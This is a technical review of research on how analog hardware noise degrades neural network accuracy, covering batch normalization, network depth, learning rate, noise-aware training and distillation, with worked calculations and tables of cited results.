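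One would expect noise to do more damage in deeper networks. If every layer adds an independent error of 10% and passes on earlier errors unchanged, the total error is about 40% after 16 layers and 71% after 50. Most experiments that disturb a whole network find that deeper versions lose more accuracy. Yang and Sze (2019), in *Design Considerations for Efficient Deep Neural Networks on Processing-in-Memory Accelerators*, tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with Gaussian noise on the output of every layer. ResNets with 50 and 152 layers were more accurate than ResNet-18 without noise, but lost accuracy faster as the noise increased and eventually fell below it. The VGG family was again the most accurate under strong noise. Yang and Sze suggest that its large layers have more redundancy and that fewer layers accumulate fewer errors.

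Other kinds of disturbance give similar results. *Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies random bit flips to the stored activations of VGG networks of four depths, all with batch normalization. The shallowest tolerated the highest rate of flips, although it had the lowest accuracy without them. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) compares LeNet-5, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and concludes that deeper networks are likely to amplify errors, but these three differ in much more than depth.

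Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization*, changed every weight in proportion to its size. With changes of about 6%, accuracy on ImageNet was 49.9% for ResNet-34, 19.5% for ResNet-50 and 9.3% for ResNet-101. According to their formula, the changes have a mean of 6% and vary only moderately around it, so nearly all weights grow together. The result therefore mainly shows that a shared error builds up from layer to layer, and is weaker evidence about random errors that can cancel.

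One-layer tests are more useful for deciding which layers to protect. Rasch and colleagues simulated four ImageNet networks with very strong PCM noise in one layer and almost none in the others, and ranked the layers by the resulting loss of accuracy. They then removed the PCM noise, starting with the most sensitive layers. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, protecting a few layers was enough to reach the target accuracy. DenseNet-121 needed protection for more than half of its weights. For WideResNet-50, even removing all the PCM noise was not enough, because the other hardware errors were too large.

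### The same networks with and without batch normalization

Fagbohungbe and Qian later tested whether batch normalization itself makes networks fragile. For *Effect of Batch Normalization on Noise Resistant Property of Deep Learning Models* (2022), they trained ResNets and VGG-16 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They trained one version of each network with batch normalization after every convolutional and fully connected layer. The CIFAR-10 ResNets also trained successfully without any batch normalization, but VGG-16 and all the CIFAR-100 networks did not, so for those they used trial and error to add back as few normalization layers as possible.

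They then added noise to all the weights, repeated each test several times and averaged the results. The table shows the accuracy of three of the networks on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Batch normalization | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | After every layer | 92.2% | 91.5% | 87.2% | 66.2% | 13.8% |
| ResNet-20 | None | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.5% | 84.9% | 61.4% |
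| ResNet-56 | After every layer | 92.7% | 88.4% | 31.8% | 22.0% | 11.1% |
| ResNet-56 | None | 87.8% | 87.8% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG-16 | After every layer | 93.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| VGG-16 | In a few places | 93.0% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 76.2% |

Batch normalization improves the accuracy of ResNet-56 by 5 points without noise but lowers it by 55 points at 10% noise. VGG-16, the most robust network of 2020, becomes the least robust once it has batch normalization after every layer.

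The effect of depth also reverses. With batch normalization, the normalized accuracy at 10% noise falls from 94.6% for ResNet-20 to 34.3% for ResNet-56, while both networks keep almost 99% without it. Fagbohungbe and Qian attribute the difference to the number of normalization layers, which grows with depth.

On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of ResNet-56 with full batch normalization fell from 69.5% to 3.3% at 10% noise, while that of the version with only a few normalization layers fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. The two versions of ResNet-20 were nearly equal at this noise level, with 55.6% and 54.8%. Networks also lost a larger share of their accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which the researchers attribute to the harder task. At high noise, part of the gap comes from guessing, since a random answer is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

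To summarize each network, they averaged its normalized accuracy over the five noise levels from 1% to 40%. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 averaged 35.8% with batch normalization and 89.7% without. This average has the same name and formula as the layer average of 2020, but it is taken over noise levels instead of layers. All layers are noisy at once, so it doesn't favour deep networks. Averages from studies with different noise levels are not comparable, because the value depends on the levels chosen.

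Fagbohungbe and Qian recommend using only as many normalization layers as a network needs to train well. For a chip with 10% noise, their figures would justify giving up 5 points of baseline accuracy. But whether the advice holds for real chips depends on why batch normalization did so much damage.

### Noise during training as an explanation

The pair's explanation starts from the way networks learn. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which shows how the network's error changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small distance against it. To save time, it uses a random batch of B examples instead of the whole dataset. With a learning rate α, the scaled gradient is

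α ∇L + (α/B) Σᵢ (∇Lᵢ − ∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient over all the data and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient for example i. The second term is a random error that averages to zero. Its expected squared size is less than

α² C / B

where C is the average squared distance between ∇Lᵢ and ∇L. Training therefore shakes the weights at random, and Fagbohungbe and Qian argue that this produces networks that tolerate noise later. Batch normalization makes the gradients smaller and smoother, which lowers C. In their account, the weights then get less practice with noise and become more fragile.

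The formula suggests that a higher learning rate should produce more robust networks, because it means more noise during training. For *Impact of Learning Rate on Noise Resistant Property of Deep Learning Models* (2022), Fagbohungbe and Qian trained ResNets of four depths at six learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.0015. They averaged the normalized accuracy over six noise levels from 1% to 40%.

| Network, on CIFAR-10 | Average at rate 0.0005 | Average at rate 0.001 | Average at rate 0.0015 |
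|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 72.3% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 72.7% | 42.2% | 25.9% |

Tripling the learning rate multiplies α² in the formula by nine, yet the networks became much less robust. This happened for all four depths on both datasets, while accuracy without noise hardly changed. At very low rates, 0.00005 and below, ResNet-20 lost both accuracy and robustness. The pair conclude that there is a best range, above which training noise becomes harmful. That is possible, but the formula does not predict where this range lies. Because this explanation allows more training noise to either help or hurt, it gives little reason to blame batch normalization for reducing that noise.

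The learning rate also changed how depth affected robustness. At the lowest rate, ResNet-56 was as robust as ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and more robust on CIFAR-100 (58.8% against 51.8%). At the highest rate, it was far less robust on both. So depth alone does not make a ResNet fragile, and comparing depths at a single learning rate can be misleading.

The same paper compares training algorithms. ResNet-20 averaged 72% with Adam, which adapts the learning rate for each weight, and 52% with plain gradient descent. The paper suggests that Adam's larger effective steps add more training noise. However, the network trained with plain gradient descent reached only 68.5% accuracy even without noise, compared with 91.9% for Adam, so it had not learned the task well.

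### Replacing the standard deviation

Developers can keep batch normalization but change how it measures the spread of a layer's outputs. The standard version, L2, divides by the standard deviation. L1 normalization divides by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. TopK normalization divides by the average of only the ten largest distances in the batch. For *Impact of L1 Batch Normalization on Analog Noise Resistant Property* (2022), Fagbohungbe and Qian trained eight networks with each version and tested them at six noise levels from 1% to 20%.

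Averaged over these levels, the normalized accuracy of ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 was 16.7% with L2, 95.0% with L1 and 88.6% with TopK. Without noise, all three versions were 92.7% accurate. For DenseNet-100, a network in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier ones, the averages were 65.2% with L2, 97.7% with L1 and 97.6% with TopK. Depth did not reduce the average with L1, which rose from 89.6% for the shallowest ResNet to 95.0% for the deepest.

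The result for standard normalization also shows how much the details of training matter. ResNet-56 averaged 35.8% in the batch normalization study, with noise up to 40%, but only 16.7% here, even though the noise went up to just 20%. The two versions were trained with different software and algorithms.

Fagbohungbe and Qian again attribute the robustness of L1 and TopK networks to training noise. They argue that L1 and TopK divide by a smaller number than L2, which makes the gradients larger and noisier. This is true of L1, since the mean absolute deviation of normally distributed values is about 0.8 standard deviations, but not of TopK. Among 1,000 such values, the ten largest distances from the mean average about 2.9 standard deviations, so TopK usually divides by a larger number than L2 does. If the size of the divisor were the cause, TopK networks should have been more fragile than L2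 networks, but they were nearly as robust as L1 networks.

### Noise in the normalization parameters

The simulated noise may also have changed batch normalization's stored mean and variance, which analog chips usually keep as exact digital numbers. These parameters are untrainable, but in the one-layer test of 2020, Fagbohungbe and Qian added noise to all the parameters of each layer, "trainable and untrainable", and treated batch normalization as a layer. They don't state separately whether the test on all weights included these parameters, but it probably did.

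This would explain the order of the three networks in 2020, because batch normalization accounts for 53 of the 107 layers in ResNet-50, 56 of the 113 in ShuffleNet, and none in VGG-16. It could also explain why ShuffleNet failed at a noise level no worse than 8-bit rounding.

Fagbohungbe and Qian are less clear about where they added noise in their 2022 batch normalization study. They write in one place that they add it to the model's parameters and in others that they add it to the weights of every layer. They mention no exception for batch normalization.

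With full batch normalization, VGG-16 scored exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10 and exactly 1.00% on CIFAR-100 at every noise level from 1% upwards. These scores suggest that the network gave the same answer for every image, because both test sets contain the same number of images for each class. With only a few normalization layers, VGG-16 scored 66.07% on CIFAR-100 at 1% noise, slightly more than without noise, but exactly 1.00% at 10% noise and above.

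A numerical failure is a likely cause, though this is an inference and not something the pair report. Batch normalization divides by the square root of the stored variance. If noise makes a variance negative, the square root has no real value, and the computer returns "not a number", an error value that can spread through all later layers. The network then gives the same meaningless answer every time.

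Even 1% noise can make a stored variance negative if the variances in a layer differ widely. Suppose that half of a layer's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half have 3. The stored variances are then 0.01 and 9, with a spread of about 4.5. Noise at 1% of that spread has a standard deviation of 0.045, more than four times the smaller variance. It makes a small variance negative about 40% of the time, and one negative variance can be enough to disable the network.

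Exact chance accuracy does not prove that this happened, because a network whose activations have become extremely large or small may also choose the same class for every image. But weight noise alone would have to cause this at 1% in every repetition, while the ResNets declined gradually.

In a similar case from the L1 study, ResNeXt-18, a relative of ResNet, had an accuracy of 68.2% on CIFAR-100 with standard normalization and no noise. Its normalized accuracy averaged 1.46% over the six noise levels, which is what it would get by giving the same answer for every image, so it must have failed completely at 1% noise too.

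Noisy statistics could also explain why both L1 and TopK helped. If these versions store the deviation itself instead of its square, the two stored values in the example are 0.1 and 3, or larger multiples of them for TopK. Their spread is 1.45, so 1% noise has a standard deviation of 0.0145, which is small enough compared with 0.1 that a stored value practically never becomes negative. Squaring exaggerates the differences between outputs, so noise proportional to the spread becomes large compared with the smallest values. This explanation works only if the noise reached the stored statistics, which Fagbohungbe and Qian neither confirm nor rule out.

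Simulations with digital batch normalization also suggest that the 2020 test exaggerated the damage. Zhou and colleagues added noise only to the weights of ResNet-50 and found that its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.9% to 73.0% at 8% of the spread and to 64.4% at 16%. In the 2020 test, the accuracy of the same type of network fell from 93% to 24% at 10%, on what appears to be the more forgiving top-5 measure. Zhou and colleagues had clipped and retrained their network first, which may explain some of the difference but probably not most of it.

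Batch normalization can still cause problems when its parameters are exact, because its stored statistics no longer match the outputs of the noisy weights. *Robust Binary Neural Network against Noisy Analog Computation*, by a separate group, also reports that batch normalization can make a network susceptible to analog noise. The network in that paper recognizes spoken keywords using weights that take only two values, and it uses another method in place of batch normalization.

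Instead of removing batch normalization, developers can recalculate its statistics on the noisy hardware. When Tsai and colleagues did this in their simulation, ResNet-101's accuracy recovered from 9.3% to 76.3%, again higher than ResNet-34's 72.1%. Their noise was mostly a shared change in the weights, which is the easiest kind to correct this way. Measuring how much harm batch normalization does under random noise would require repeating the 2022 comparison with noise in only the convolutional and fully connected weights, a test that Fagbohungbe and Qian do not report.

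## LeNet and ResNet-50: why noise lowers accuracy and what retraining recovers

As weight noise increases, a network usually keeps nearly all of its accuracy at first, then loses it quickly. Two short calculations explain much of this pattern, one of how errors pass from layer to layer and the other of how large an error in the final scores must be to change the answer. Retraining with simulated noise lets a network tolerate more noise, but it doesn't recover all of the lost accuracy.

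### How weight noise grows from layer to layer

Consider a network with L layers and no activation functions, in which every output is a weighted sum of n inputs. The weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ_w. Each weight also has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation ησ_w, so η is the noise level relative to the spread of the weights.

The power of a layer's activations is their mean square. If the inputs have power P, the product of an exact weight and an input has an average square of σ_w²P. The products are as often positive as negative, so the cross terms cancel on average and the squares add up to nσ_w²P. The weight errors add another nη²σ_w²P. A noisy layer therefore multiplies the power by nσ_w²(1 + η²) instead of nσ_w², and after L layers

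noise power / signal power = (1 + η²)^L − 1

At η = 10%, the noise power is 17% of the signal power after 16 layers and 64% after 50. The typical error is the square root of this ratio, or 42% and 80% of the signal. These values are higher than the 40% and 71% estimated earlier for errors that only add up, because the weight errors in later layers also multiply the errors from earlier ones.

The width n cancels out of the formula because, in this model, a wider layer increases the noise and the signal in the same proportion. Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, found something similar for threshold units, whose output depends only on whether the weighted sum is positive. The probability of a wrong output rose with the number of layers and the percentage change in the weights, but it hardly depended on width once the layers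 had about 100 neurons or more.

### Where real networks depart from the estimate

In residual networks such as ResNet-50, the shortcuts carry part of the signal past the noisy weights. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of three convolutional layers. In a plain stack of 48 layers, 10% noise would build up to 61% of the signal power. If the shortcut and the layers of each block contribute equal power, the total is only 27%. (This ignores the few shortcuts that contain a layer of their own.)

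Training also makes the weights depend on each other and on the inputs, whereas the formula assumes independence. Suppose a neuron sums 100 products of size 1, each with a random error of 0.1. The errors typically total about 1. If the products have random signs, as in the formula, their sum is typically about 10, so the error is 10% of it. If training has given them all the same sign, the sum is 100 and the error is 1%. In that case a wider layer does reduce the effect of noise. The effect can instead grow when an output is a small difference between large contributions.

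The objection that random weights differ from trained ones is old. *Robustness of feedforward neural networks* (Piché, 1992) derived formulas for the output error of networks with random inputs and weights. *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Perceptron* criticizes that model for not matching real networks closely.

The errors may not be independent either, since drift that all cells share doesn't average out.

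Activation functions also change the errors. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (Semenova, Larger and Brunner, 2021) analysed networks with noise in the neurons instead of the weights. In a network where each neuron averages its inputs, errors stopped accumulating when the slope of the activation function stayed below 1, because each layer then shrank the errors it received. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so it passes their errors on in full, but it removes the errors of neurons that stay at zero.

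Trained weights can enlarge errors again. In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) calculated how much each weight matrix multiplies the variance of the noise. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, the factors after the first hidden layer were 13, 17 and 24. With hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 neurons, they were 9, 5 and 7, and the network tolerated more noise. Maksimov et al. use these factors to explain why noise in early layers did the most harm, but the factors leave out the activation function. The sigmoid in these networks has a slope of at most 1/4, so it divides the variance of small errors by at least 16. This offsets nearly all of the growth between hidden layers.

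### Why accuracy holds and then falls

As in the two-by-two example, the answer changes when the error exceeds the margin between the top two classes. Suppose their scores differ by g, and noise adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s to each. Their difference then has an error with standard deviation s√2, and the two classes swap places with probability

Φ(−g / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a gap of 2, the formula gives:

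| Noise on each score | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | less than 1 in 100 million |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 8% |
| 1.5 | 17% |
| 3.0 | 32% |

Tripling the noise from 0.5 to 1.5 makes a swap about 70 times as likely. An image with a gap of 0.2 has a 39% chance of a swap even at a noise of 0.5. A network's accuracy is an average over images with different gaps, so it starts to fall when the noise is about as large as the gaps of a large share of the images. With more classes, there are usually more scores close to the highest one, which is one reason to expect accuracy to start falling at a lower noise level on ImageNet than on a task with ten classes.

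Accuracy falls more steeply with noise in deeper networks. In the linear model with 50 layers, doubling the weight noise from 10% to 20% raises the noise power more than ninefold, from 64% to 611% of the signal power.

In measurements by Maksimov and colleagues, the smallest network, with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, recognized about 94% of handwritten digits without noise. Adding noise to the neurons' outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, hardly changed its accuracy until the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.14. At ten times that noise level, accuracy fell to 31.6%.

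### Bias and variance in a noisy LeNet

Noise can make a network's outputs scatter, and it can also shift their average. For *Noisy Machines*, Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects in LeNet, a small classifier for handwritten digits. Their version had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons, and it was 99.19% accurate without noise. They ran 100 copies with different random errors in the weights and split the average squared error of the outputs into two parts:

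average of (f − y)² = average of (f − f̄)² + average of (f̄ − y)²

For a given image, f is the output of one noisy copy, f̄ is the average output of all the copies, and y is the correct output. The variance, (f − f̄)², measures how much the copies disagree. The squared bias, (f̄ − y)², measures how far their average is from the correct answer.

Without noise, the variance is zero and the squared bias equals the network's ordinary error. Both grew as Zhou and colleagues added noise, and the variance overtook the squared bias when the noise reached about 60% of the weights' spread. Ordinary training minimizes the error only for the exact weights, so it does nothing to limit either increase.

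In a linear network, independent errors with a mean of zero would leave the average output unchanged. The growing bias therefore comes from nonlinear functions. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weighted sum of 0 outputs 0. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the sum, ReLU replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the average output rises to about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias to ReLU, but they measured the outputs after softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Softmax is also nonlinear, so it can add to the bias.

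Averaging the outputs of several noisy copies of a network reduces the variance but not the bias, so a chip that averaged several runs on the same image would still have some error even if all of its noise changed from run to run.

### Depth, width and lost information

The group also measured how much a noisy output still reveals about the input. This quantity is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

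where X is the input and Y the output. The entropy H(Y) measures how varied the outputs are over all images, and H(Y|X) measures how varied they are when the same image runs repeatedly. Without noise, the same image always gives the same output, so H(Y|X) is zero. If noise alone determines the output, the two entropies are equal and no information about the image remains. Zhou and colleagues estimated both from 200 images, with 100 noisy runs of each, after sorting each of the ten output probabilities into four bins.

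The information fell towards zero as the noise increased, faster in a deeper LeNet and more slowly in a wider one with 128 and 256 filters and 2,048 neurons. Accuracy followed the same order. All layers were noisy at once, so these results don't rely on the per-layer average that misleadingly favoured deep networks in the VGG-16 and ResNet-50 tests.

However, the deeper version differed from the baseline in width as well as depth. Zhou and colleagues made it by placing two layers with only 16 filters each in front of the baseline, so all the information about an image had to pass through these narrow, noisy layers.

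Later work suggests that such bottlenecks lower accuracy. Zhou, Garcia Redondo and colleagues (2021), in *AnalogNets*, simulated a phase-change memory chip running a small network that detects people in images. Although removing two narrow early layers left the network with fewer weights, it raised accuracy one day after the weights were written from 83.0% to 85.7% with 8-bit output converters. With 4-bit converters, accuracy rose from 54.1%, close to guessing, to 79.4%.

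Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, proved a limit on how much information can survive. They considered networks without shortcuts whose neurons output 0 or 1 and give the wrong value with probability ξ. With n neurons in a layer, at most a fraction

1 − (4ξ − 4ξ²)ⁿ

of the information gets through that layer, and the fractions for successive layers multiply. For ξ = 10%, ten layers of two neurons can preserve at most 25% of the information. For ten layers of ten neurons, the limit is already 99.96%. The proof therefore supports avoiding very narrow layers, but says almost nothing about networks with hundreds of neurons per layer, which may lose far more information than the limit requires.

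Two things could explain why the wider LeNet has an advantage even though Stevenson and colleagues found that width hardly matters. The baseline's convolutional layers have 32 and 64 filters, fewer than the 100 or so neurons for which that finding holds. Trained weights can also make a signal add up more effectively than noise does, as in the example with 100 products of the same sign. One comparison of LeNets is not enough to tell which reason matters more.

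### Training with noise

Noise-aware training exposes the network to simulated noise while it can still adapt. Zhou and colleagues do it as follows:

1. They train the network normally, clip its weights to a fixed range and train it again until it regains its accuracy.
2. For each batch of examples, they draw a new random error for every weight, with a standard deviation equal to a fixed share of the range.
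3. They run the batch through the network with the disturbed weights and compare the outputs with the correct answers.
4. They calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, and apply the changes to the stored, undisturbed weights.
5. They discard the random errors and continue with the next batch.

During training, the errors differ in every batch, so the network cannot learn to correct any particular set and has to learn weights that work under most sets. The chip later receives these weights without the training noise and adds its own.

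Without clipping, training could make simulated noise of a fixed size harmless by making all the weights larger. Larger weights would not help on a real chip, where the largest weight maps to the highest conductance whatever its value. Joshi and colleagues also clip the weights, but they recalculate the noise from the largest weight after every update, which they found important for successful training. Zhou and colleagues got more stable training and better results with a fixed range.

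Joshi and colleagues trace the method to *Enhanced MLP performance and fault tolerance resulting from synaptic weight noise* (Murray and Edwards, 1994). The pair also gave a mathematical reason for it in a shorter, earlier paper, *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*. Let o be an output of the network, ε its difference from the correct value, and σᵢ the standard deviation of the noise on weight wᵢ. For small noise, the average error during training is approximately

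½ε² + ½ Σᵢ σᵢ² [(∂o/∂wᵢ)² + ε ∂²o/∂wᵢ²]

The term ½ε² is the error without noise. The squared derivative penalises strong dependence on individual weights. One weight with a sensitivity of 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares, while ten weights with a sensitivity of 0.1 each add only 0.1 in total. Training with noise therefore favours networks whose output depends slightly on many weights rather than strongly on a few. The term with the second derivative can be positive or negative, and it shrinks as the error falls.

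Murray and Edwards tested this on two small tasks, recognizing letters of 5 by 5 pixels and finding eyes in photographs of faces. During training, they added random errors of up to 40% of each weight, lowering the noise to 1% near the end. When they then removed up to 25% of the weights at random, networks trained with more noise were less affected. Accuracy at finding eyes in new images also rose, from 67.9% without training noise to 75.4% with the most noise. Removing weights is a harsher and rarer fault than the small errors in every cell of an analog chip, so these tests supported the general idea more than its use for analog inference.

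### Learning from a noise-free teacher

Zhou and colleagues added distillation, in which one network, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger than the student. Here the teacher is the clean network from step 1, and the student starts as a copy of it and trains with noise.

The teacher provides more information than a correct label does. A label says only that an image shows a cat, while the teacher's scores may also indicate that it looks more like a dog than a truck. To bring out these differences, Zhou and colleagues divide the scores zᵢ by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

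qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Scores of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck give probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.2% at T = 1. At T = 6, which the group used, the probabilities become about 51%, 31% and 19%.

The student minimizes a sum of two errors:

error against the correct labels + αT² × error against the teacher's probabilities

The second error uses the student's scores divided by the same temperature. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures, and α sets how much the teacher influences training. The group used α = 1 and added the usual penalty on large weights.

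Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for why a teacher helps. First, noise reduces the information that a network can carry, so the noisy student resembles a smaller network, and distillation is known to help smaller networks. Second, a high temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the weights, which may keep training stable under noise. Dividing all scores by 6 doesn't change which is highest, so the second explanation applies to how the student learns, not to how robust its final answers are. They left a formal analysis for later.

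### What retraining recovered

The largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which had a top-1 accuracy of 74.9% before noise was added. The weights were clipped at two standard deviations on either side of zero, so noise at 6% of the clipped range is about 24% of a standard deviation.

| Noise relative to the range | Relative to the spread | No retraining | Trained with noise | With noise and a teacher |
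|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 73.0% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| 4% | 16% | 64.4% | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| 6% | 24% | 46.3% | 65.3% | 67.5% |

Noise at 6% of the range lowers the original network's accuracy by 28.7 points. Training with noise recovers 19.0 of them and the teacher another 2.2, which leaves a loss of 7.4 points. At 2%, training with noise and the teacher each recover only about half a point. The results varied by less than 0.2 points between runs, so even these small gains are probably real, although the group trained only two networks for each setting.

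The first column of results also shows how much the linear model overestimates the effect of noise. For noise at 24% of the spread, it predicts that noise power will be 15 times signal power after 50 layers, or three times with shortcuts. Yet without retraining, ResNet-50 chose the right category out of 1,000 almost half the time, so its trained weights must have protected it far better than random weights would.

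The group found that on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 tolerated about 40% more noise, or almost twice the noise power, when trained with both noise and a teacher network than with noise alone. It is less clear how much the network needed retraining, because the paper describes the original as performing "very poorly" under noise, but one of its tables lists an accuracy of about 90% with noise at 10% of the range.

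They also trained a ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights and activations, apparently on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 92.9% without noise. Noise at 7.3% of the weight range lowered this to 80.9% without retraining and 90.3% after noise training. Training with a full-precision teacher kept accuracy within one percentage point of 92.9% for noise up to about 7% of the range. The range was wider here because it covered all but the most extreme 0.2% of the weights. If the weights are normally distributed, 7.3% of this range is about 45% of their standard deviation, nearly twice the strongest noise in the ResNet-50 test.

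The teacher made the student less sensitive to noise. Noise at 5.7% of the range lowered the accuracy of the student with a teacher by about 0.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for the student without one. The teacher had more precise weights than the student, so it might have helped only with the rounding, but then the student should have been more accurate without noise too. Instead, it was slightly less accurate than the student without a teacher when the noise was off, and more accurate only under noise.

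### Later work on teachers and retraining

*Neural Network Compression for Noisy Storage Devices* (2021) tests distillation with weights stored in phase-change memory. A ResNet-20 student learned from a larger ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-10. In one storage scheme with three cells per weight, an ordinarily trained ResNet-20 was 48.4% accurate. Distillation without noise raised this to 73.4%, and distillation with noise raised it to 81.8%. In a scheme that protected the weights better, the same three networks scored 89.7%, 90.0% and 91.3%. A teacher can therefore help even if the student never trains with noise, but it helps less when the stored weights are more accurate. The comparison doesn't include a network trained with noise but no teacher, so it doesn't show how much the teacher adds to noise training.

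Rasch and colleagues found distillation especially useful for networks with many possible outputs, such as text predictors that choose the next word from a large vocabulary. They used a temperature of 10 and gave the teacher's probabilities 75% of the weight in training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) called noise training, combined with aids such as distillation, a fundamental tool for analog hardware.

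Retraining can work without a teacher, as in *AnalogNets*, which combines noise training with simulated converters. Without retraining, its network for recognizing spoken keywords scored 9.4%, little better than guessing, after a simulated day on a chip. Training with weight noise alone raised this to 95.4% with 8-bit converters but only to 15.1% with 4-bit converters. Including the converters' limits in the training raised the 4-bit score to 89.5%, which is a reason to retrain with a model of the full hardware.

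Some networks don't recover even after retraining. In *AnalogNAS-Bench*, Bessalah, Abdelmoumen and colleagues (2025) simulated a large family of small CIFAR-10 classifiers on analog hardware. Their median accuracy was 90.4% on digital hardware, 60.7% on analog hardware without retraining and 85.5% with it. Networks that scored below 20% before retraining averaged 65.7% afterwards, and some that exceeded 90% on digital hardware stayed below 40%.

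The networks that failed relied heavily on 1 by 1 convolutions, which occupy little of a crossbar, and on paths made only of shortcuts or pooling, which have no weights to retrain. The order of operations also mattered, as two networks with the same operations in different orders scored 86.0% and 44.3% under noise before retraining.

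## Noise on activations and noise that changes after training

In an analog chip, noise affects the stored weights, but thermal noise and crossbar output noise also change the sums that a layer computes. Researchers simulate this second kind as activation noise by keeping the weights exact and adding a random error to each output of a layer. Unlike a programming error, this error changes each time the network processes an input, so the same image can get different answers on successive runs.

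Weight errors and activation noise also affect weak signals differently. In the two-by-two example, weight errors of 0.03 change the answer about one time in seven. Halving both inputs also halves the outputs, their margin and the error, so the odds stay the same. Activation noise does not shrink with the inputs, so noise that causes the same error at full input strength changes the answer about 30% of the time when the inputs are halved.

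Some simulations scale the noise to the signal by multiplying each output by a random number with a mean of 1. If this multiplicative noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, an output of 5 has a typical error of 1, an output of 0.5 has an error of 0.1, and an output of 0 has none. Real cells don't follow this rule exactly, because when contributions of 5 and −5 cancel in a column, the sum is zero but the cells' noise remains.

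### Walking through a network layer by layer

In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) of Heidelberg University added Gaussian noise after a single layer, increased it until accuracy fell to chance, and then moved on to the next layer. They trained a separate network for each position and noise level, and ran more than 200,000 experiments.

They summarize robustness as the midpoint noise level μ, which they find by fitting an S-shaped curve to the accuracy a at each noise level σ:

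a(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/s))

Here a_max is the highest accuracy, a_min is the lowest (usually that of random guessing), and s sets how gradually the curve falls. At the midpoint, σ = μ, the network has lost half of its advantage over guessing. A network with ten classes and a highest accuracy of 75% would have an accuracy of 42.5% there, which is already too low for most purposes. Two networks with the same midpoint can start to lose accuracy at different noise levels.

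The table gives midpoints for additive noise in all layers at once. They are standard deviations in the units of the activations, not percentages, so a network with larger activations has a higher midpoint without being more precise.

| Network and task | Batch normalization | Midpoint, ordinary training | Midpoint, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.20 | 1.95 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | No | 0.25 | 1.62 |
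| Three fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.33 | 2.11 |
| Three fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | No | 1.63 | 2.89 |
| CNN-S, spoken keywords | Yes | 0.24 | 3.73 |
| CNN-S, spoken keywords | No | 1.85 | 7.89 |

These tests add no noise at the batch normalization layers, so they also help show whether batch normalization itself makes networks fragile. With ordinary training, all ten combinations of network and dataset had a lower midpoint with batch normalization than without it, for both additive and multiplicative noise. Differences in activation size could explain the additive result, but not the multiplicative one. For LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, the multiplicative midpoint was 0.22 with batch normalization and 0.28 without. Batch normalization seems to reduce robustness somewhat, though far less than the collapse of VGG-16 at 1% noise suggested. After training with multiplicative noise,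 the difference nearly disappeared for most networks.

When noise was added to one layer at a time, the first and last layers of LeNet-5 were generally more sensitive than the hidden ones. The main exception was the version without batch normalization, whose last two layers tolerated the most noise. Developers who round weights to few bits also find the first and last layers more sensitive, and often give them extra precision.

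Such a ranking can guide which layers a chip runs several times, with the outputs averaged. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* compares two ways of dividing the same number of runs among the layers. Running every layer of a small digit classifier twice gave 68.2% accuracy, while running the first layer eight times, the third twice and the others once gave 87.1%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were only 2 to 5 percentage points.

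### How a network can outgrow the noise

Training with noise helps partly by making the weights larger, which can reduce the relative effect of activation noise, as it does for weight noise of a fixed size. If a layer's weights all grow by a factor of k, its output becomes kWx + z, where Wx is the original signal and z is the noise. Batch normalization then divides by the spread of the outputs, which removes the factor k from the signal and reduces the noise to z/k.

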